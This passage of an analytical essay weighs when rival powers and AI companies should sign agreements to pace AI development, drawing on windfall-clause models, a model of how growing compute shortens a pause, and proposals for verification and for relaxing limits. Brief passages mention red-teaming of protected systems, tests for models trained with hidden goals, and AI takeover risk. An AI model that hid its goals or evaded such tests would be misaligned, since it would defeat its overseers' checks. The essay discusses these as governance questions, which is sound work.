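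Some of the cooperation also started before the incidents. American and Chinese officials held talks on AI risks in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Joe Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The 2026 understanding extends that idea to other military decisions. It responds to the danger of a machine starting or escalating a war, and that danger would remain even if AI systems did exactly what their developers intended.

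Companies also have reasons other than fear to support pacing. A voluntary accord may help them avoid stricter laws, and outside evaluators may reassure customers and investors after an embarrassing summer. A company that is ahead may favour a slower pace to keep its lead. Company leaders may still be sincere, but their support for pacing would be better evidence of fear if they had given up more for it.

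The people who would have to sign a limit may not be very afraid, so the weak response does not prove that danger fails to produce cooperation. VOA reported that Trump, speaking in Shenzhen, called the technology "almost completely good" but added that "we have to be careful". Three days later Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, published an essay warning that people could lose control of far more capable systems. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, responded by calling for an urgent pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence.

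It is also early, since the test ban came almost ten months after the missile crisis, and only about four months passed between the attack on Hugging Face and the Shenzhen summit. The trade truce may help to tell the explanations apart. It runs until 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. If the truce collapses and the two governments keep exchanging test methods and incident reports anyway, a shared fear of AI will look like a better explanation than it does now.

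## Whether to settle while fear is high

None of the 2026 agreements limits how fast anyone may develop AI or specifies who should hold power afterwards, so rivals can still choose when to settle those questions. Fear of catastrophe gives them a reason to settle soon, and alignment progress may remove that reason. Uncertainty about who will win is another reason to sign early, and that uncertainty could disappear even if AI remains dangerous.

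### Before there is a favourite

Suppose two parties each value a share of resources at the square root of that share, and racing and settling are equally dangerous. If each has an even chance of winning the race, each will accept any share above 25%. Once one of them is 90% likely to win, it will insist on at least 81% and reject an equal split.

Fear of racing can keep a leader willing to split equally for longer. With linear values and a 5% settlement risk, a leader facing a 40% race risk will accept an equal split until it is about 79% likely to win. At a 10% race risk, it will refuse once its chance of winning passes 53%. A party that wants equal terms therefore has to sign while racing is dangerous or while the race has no clear favourite.

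*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019) proposes that AI companies use this uncertainty by each agreeing now to donate part of any future profits so large that only a fundamental breakthrough in AI could produce them. A company would owe nothing on profits below 0.1% of gross world product, 1% of profits between 0.1% and 1%, 20% of those between 1% and 10%, and 50% of those above 10%.

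In their example, a company that earned $5 trillion in 2060 would owe about $488 billion a year. If it signed with only a 1% chance of such profits, and discounted future costs at 10% a year, the promise would cost it about $650 million in today's terms, roughly 60% more than the largest corporate donor gave in cash in 2015. With a 50% chance, the same promise would cost about $32 billion.

The low expected cost also makes the promise easier to defend under American corporate law, because courts judge managers by what they could expect at the time. O'Keefe and colleagues compare the promise to the stock options that Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg in 2005. He eventually made more than $5.3 billion from them, but they were reasonable pay when the company was small.

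The windfall clause was meant to spread the benefits of AI, but it could also make a race safer. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds the clause to the race model by Armstrong and colleagues, in which teams cut corners on safety to win. A team that must give away part of the prize if it wins gains less by cutting corners. If both teams pledge the whole prize, neither has any reason to cut corners, and both choose complete safety.

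Firms might accept even that extreme version. Suppose two firms consider a rival's victory as bad as a disaster and will know each other's capabilities when they race. If the race carries a 67% risk of disaster, the formulas imply that each firm should sign if it values the prize going to good causes at least 17% as much as winning and keeping the prize. At a 42% risk, the threshold is 29%. Bova and colleagues likewise find that firms join more often when competition is more dangerous. They suggest that the clause take effect only when every competitor has joined, so that no firm loses by signing first.

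They also find that firms rarely want to withdraw once they know who is ahead. In a close race, the leader has reason to stay because it still needs its rival to stop cutting corners. But a leader that is far enough ahead can win while taking every precaution, so the clause costs it money without making it safer. In the more dangerous of the two races above, no lead is that large. In the other, where safety reduces performance less, the leader is that far ahead a quarter of the time. Alignment progress that reduces the performance lost to safety would therefore make more leaders want to withdraw.

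### Why the leader may prefer to wait

In the earlier bargain, cutting the race risk from 40% to 10% raised the leader's share in an equal split of the range from 63% to 69%. A leader that expects such progress within a year should refuse 63% now unless signing would avoid a risk of catastrophe above about 9% during that year.

The laggard will find it hard to exploit today's fear if both sides expect it to pass. Suppose the year of waiting carries a 2% risk, and both are sure they could still make a deal afterwards. The leader will insist on about 68% and the laggard on 30%, because each could get nearly that much by waiting. Only 2% is left to bargain over, and if they split it equally, the laggard gets 31%. It would get 35% if the alignment progress had only an even chance of happening. Signing early therefore helps the laggard most when the leader doubts that alignment will improve, or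 when waiting is dangerous.

Some people want the leader to wait to settle so that it can increase its lead. Rendall and colleagues discuss a 2024 plan by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, in which the United States would race ahead. It could then use part of its lead for safety work and negotiate an international safety regime from a position of strength. Rendall and colleagues object that the plan assumes that China would not start a preventive war, that Washington could then intimidate Beijing or overthrow its government without unacceptable losses, and that an American government with such a lead would still care about a safety regime.

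### Holding the leader to its promise

Suppose the leader has a 70% chance of winning a race and signs a deal for 63% of the prize while the race risk is 40%. With a 5% settlement risk, the deal is worth about 59.5% of the prize to the leader. If alignment progress then cuts the race risk below 15%, the leader does better by leaving. At a 10% race risk, racing is worth 63% of the prize, so a penalty worth 3.5% of the prize would keep the leader in the deal. But if leaving by surprise raised its chance of winning to 85%, the penalty would have to be 17% of the prize.

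Verification can reduce the penalty a deal needs, because a leader gains less of a head start if it cannot leave secretly. A notice period also reduces the head start from leaving openly, provided inspectors can check that the departing state keeps to the limit until the period ends.

The two sides could also exchange benefits in stages. The laggard might open its markets and supply materials for as long as the leader complied. The leader might pay the laggard its share of AI income each year, but it could stop once it no longer feared a race, as in Stafford and Trager's model. The laggard would be safer if it received lasting protection at the start, such as its own copies of the models or control of some of the data centres.

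Penalties are weakest against a party that expects to become dominant. Finke thinks the main penalty for breaking an AI agreement might be damage to a state's reputation, which matters more if countries with advanced AI still gain from trading with countries without it. A stronger option is hardware that needs a digital key from each signatory, so any signatory could halt the others' development by withholding its key. This would work even against a leader with no interest in trade, but Finke does not assume that such hardware will be available.

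Domestic law can make leaving a treaty slower and more public. If a legislature wrote the limit into a statute, a new government would have to repeal the statute as well as withdraw from the treaty. Without such a law, policy can change quickly. The United States left the Paris climate agreement, rejoined it, and four years later gave notice that it would leave again. Companies could make their promises binding through contracts, but O'Keefe and colleagues worry about loopholes and creative accounting. Bova and colleagues add that a company with a windfall might be powerful enough to disrupt the courts.

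### How growing computing power shortens an agreement

An agreement to pause may become harder to enforce even if neither side changes its mind about the danger. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two countries, one six months behind the other, that stop improving their AI but continue safety research. Both keep adding chips, so a country that cheats later in the pause can advance faster, and its rival has less time to respond.

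Cheating pays only if the rival doesn't find out in time. In Gan's main example, cooperation is worth 2.5 to each country, cheating without a response is worth 3.2, and a race is worth 1. If inspectors catch a cheat in time, its rival restarts development and both are back in the race. At the start of the pause, the follower would need 12 months to catch up in secret, and a 32% chance of catching it within that time is enough to deter it. As the time shrinks, inspectors have to work faster to maintain the same chance, which costs more:

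| Months into the pause | Time the follower needs to catch up | Cost of enough monitoring, for each country | Gain from cooperating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 0.86 | 1.5 |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 1.20 | 1.5 |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 1.46 | 1.5 |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 1.80 | 1.5 |

After about 19 months, monitoring costs more than either country gains from the agreement. If monitoring cost half as much, the agreement could last nearly 32 months. If it cost twice as much, the countries would never sign. If the computing power of the chip stock doubled every three months instead of every six, the agreement could last only 11 months, so limiting chip production as well as chip use should give an agreement more time.

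Close rivals have less time from the start. If the follower had as much computing power as the leader but was still six months behind, it would catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12. At the original cost of monitoring, the two countries could not sustain an agreement at all.

Alignment research can lengthen the agreement if the follower country matches the leader's safety research and inspectors verify this. Cooperation then becomes safer and more valuable, and the agreement in the main example can last about 25 months. But progress that makes racing safer shortens the agreement. When Gan uses a scenario in which a race carries a 28% risk of catastrophe, the agreement barely survives its first days at the original monitoring cost and lasts about five months at half that cost.

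Extreme danger can also prevent an agreement. In a scenario where racing carries an 80% risk, the leader would rather stay paused than restart after catching the follower cheating. The follower can therefore cheat without fearing a response, and no amount of monitoring deters it. The threat to restart becomes believable only after six months of safety research, and four months later monitoring has become too expensive. This suggests that the best time to begin a pause is not always when fear is highest, although the two countries could do safety research together before the pause.

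Gan chose the values of cooperation and the monitoring costs for illustration, so the dates are not forecasts. The dates also depend on the assumption that a temporary lead is decisive. In the main example, a follower that cheated would overtake the paused leader, but once the leader restarted, it would still be first to build AI that surpasses human scientists. If only finishing first mattered, the follower would have much less reason to cheat.

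### The case for waiting

Frightened negotiators may agree to bad terms, and those terms could last. Finke surveyed major treaties on weapons and the environment and found that none included criteria for deciding when the treaty had achieved its purpose and could end. Most only set out how a dissatisfied country could leave. A hasty AI agreement might stay in force after it had become useless, or collapse while it was still needed.

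But negotiators don't have to decide everything at once. In the 1985 Vienna Convention, governments agreed to study damage to the ozone layer before they committed to specific cuts. Because AI changes so fast, Finke would reverse that order and start the limits immediately. While the limits were in force, the parties would learn more and work out the hardest question, which is when to lift them.

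A quick deal between two powers could also ignore everybody else. That is a serious objection, but waiting may not help the excluded countries. Some of them supply equipment that AI developers need, and could threaten to withhold it. They may lose that leverage once one country has a dominant AI. Negotiators could let other countries join later on equal terms and, as the Windfall Clause would, reserve part of the benefits for them.

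An early limit might entrench the companies and countries that are ahead, depending on the kind of limit. A licence that only today's largest companies can afford would keep newcomers out, while a cap on computing power would let smaller developers grow until they reach it. An unrestrained race could entrench its winner far more firmly than either kind of limit.

The danger of fixing values too early is harder to address. A treaty on the distant future might cover who owns resources in space or what rights digital minds should have, and people may understand these questions much better in a few decades. An early agreement on these questions should mostly keep options open. For example, governments could ban anyone from claiming large parts of space for now, without deciding who should eventually own them.

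Later negotiators might also have AI systems that can find compromises and predict the effects of each proposal. But the leader would probably have the best systems, and the laggard might not trust their advice. People may also be less willing to negotiate by then. Rendall and colleagues warn that apparent success in aligning AI could make people complacent, just as the absence of nuclear war has led states to behave as if deterrence will work forever.

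### A convention that waits for a signal

The philosopher William MacAskill tries to combine the advantages of acting early with those of waiting in *A global convention to govern the intelligence explosion*, which the research organisation Forethought published in 2026. An intelligence explosion is a period in which AI greatly speeds up technological progress, including progress in AI itself. He proposes that the United States promise in advance to pause frontier AI development for one month when that period begins. Countries that verifiably paused too could send delegates to a convention to draft treaties on AI, new weapons, resources in space, protecting democracy and the rights of digital beings.

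A panel of experts would decide when to start, guided by technical tests, investment figures and economic data. MacAskill wants the signal to come before AI poses a serious risk of takeover, and before one country is so powerful that others can no longer threaten it. He also wants it to come late enough for politicians to see that an intelligence explosion is near and for AI to help with the negotiations. An announced starting point would turn a gradual change into an event that governments and the public could prepare for.

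MacAskill argues that the leading country would have reason to pause even if it could take everything by continuing, because a pause would make other countries less likely to steal its models, cut off its supplies or attack it. Political leaders might also fear that an intelligence explosion would undermine their own power. And if the country was more than a month ahead, it would still be ahead after a month's pause.

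These reasons explain why a country might attend the convention better than they explain why it would obey the resulting treaties. MacAskill accepts that the United States might soon be powerful enough to ignore the treaties. He hopes it would choose to comply, or that the treaties would include a means of enforcement, such as moving further AI development into an international project.

One month is also very short, since even the Limited Test Ban Treaty, which covered only one subject, took years to negotiate. MacAskill expects most of the drafting to be done before the convention, as is common with new constitutions. He also allows for an extension, but a longer pause would use up more of the leader's advantage.

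A commenter on the proposal suggested that AI might meet the panel's tests without an intelligence explosion, or that governments might neglect the dangers of gradual progress while waiting for one. The commenter also noted that countries might offer larger concessions if they thought they would never have to honour them. The Windfall Clause relies on the same logic, but a government that signed for that reason may be the first to withdraw when it has to make the concessions.

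### When a limit should relax

A trigger starts an agreement, but the parties also need to know when to relax it. Finke rates several possible conditions:

| Condition for relaxing the limit | Tracks the real risk | Easy to verify | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed date | Low | High | Developers can prepare to sprint when the date arrives |
| No serious AI incidents | Medium | High | Someone could cause an incident to keep the limit in place |
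| A single global AI project | Medium | High | A country whose membership is essential could block it |
| Progress in safety and preparedness | High | Medium | Governments and experts may disagree about how much is enough |

Progress in safety and preparedness is the only condition that Finke rates highly for tracking the risk. It is also the one developers would have most reason to game, since they would profit from passing the tests whether or not their systems were safe. Finke therefore recommends combining a fixed term with conditions. The agreement would last five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and damage to society. If governments could not agree on the conditions by then, they could extend the limit for two years or let it end.

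A limit that disappears if the sides haven't agreed by a deadline gives a great deal of power to whichever side wants it to end. A leader that no longer feared a race could refuse every proposal and wait for the deadline. It would gain less from refusing if the limit rose gradually after a deadlock instead of disappearing.

### One clause worked through

Suppose the United States, China and the NATO countries agree that for five years nobody may train an AI with more than a set amount of computing power. A verification clause would require them to declare their large data centres, admit inspectors and conduct large training runs only in inspected centres. It would also set how quickly inspectors had to detect a violation. In Gan's example, detection after ten months would be soon enough at the start of a pause, but too late a year into it. The clause might allow six months in the first year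 and four in the second, which would leave time to respond.

To raise the limit, developers would have to provide evidence about the more powerful systems that a higher limit would allow, because a method that works on today's systems might fail on them. They could train one system at the proposed limit in an isolated, inspected facility. Even this would carry some risk, so each increase should be small.

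Examiners would then try to make the system cause harm. In one study Finke describes, testers spent 3,000 hours attacking a protected system, and none succeeded on all ten test cases. When anyone could try, several people succeeded within five days. The clause should therefore require an open challenge, perhaps using a copy of the safeguards on a weaker system, so that the public never has access to the dangerous one.

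Tests for hidden goals are less developed. One team could train several models to have hidden goals, and the examiners would have to find them without help. Passing would show that the examiners could detect the kinds of goals the team had thought of, but not that they could detect every kind. A serious unexplained incident in the previous year would block an increase, but a year without one would not be enough to justify it.

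Each side could nominate an equal number of members to an expert panel, with a few more whom both accepted. The leader will usually want a quick increase, and the laggard may want a slow one, because the laggard gets better terms while racing is dangerous. Requiring unanimity would let either side block an increase for selfish reasons, so a two-thirds majority might be better. Governments would set the standard in advance, since they may disagree with experts about how to weigh, for example, unemployment against the risk of rogue AI. The panel would judge only whether the evidence met that standard.

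A signatory could still leave if an outsider began to catch up. Finke's four-month notice period would give the others time to react, but in Gan's example, by month 32 of a pause, a follower would also need about four months to catch up. A state could give notice, start cheating the same day and catch up by the time the notice period ended. Inspections would therefore have to become more frequent during the notice period.

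### Speed and the long-term future

An agreement on speed will need regular changes. As algorithms improve, a fixed cap on computing power allows more capable AI every year. The signatories might have to lower the cap to keep the same protection, even while safety research gives them reasons to raise it. If researchers removed the danger, the agreement could end without much loss, unless it was also preventing a war or a coup.

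An agreement on how to divide the long-term future has to last much longer. An expiry date would defeat its purpose, because the winner could wait until then and dictate new terms. Uncertainty about who will win the race is a better reason to sign such an agreement than fear of misalignment, especially for parties that would rather have a secure share than gamble on getting everything.

The terms can still leave room for change. Payments under the Windfall Clause depend on a company's profits relative to the world economy, so the terms would still work if AI made the world a hundred times richer. A treaty could similarly guarantee each party protection from attack and a share of future resources, and let later generations decide how to use those resources.

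Rivals might negotiate both agreements together, because a laggard that gives up its chance to overtake will want a guaranteed share in return. But the two should not have the same exit clause, or solving alignment could end both. Even without an exit clause, a state can sometimes withdraw under Article 62 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which Finke quotes, if the circumstances that led it to sign have fundamentally changed. A government that signed out of fear could claim that safer AI was such a change. The article covers only changes that the parties did not foresee, so they could weaken that claim by stating in the treaty that they expect alignment to improve and intend the division to survive it.
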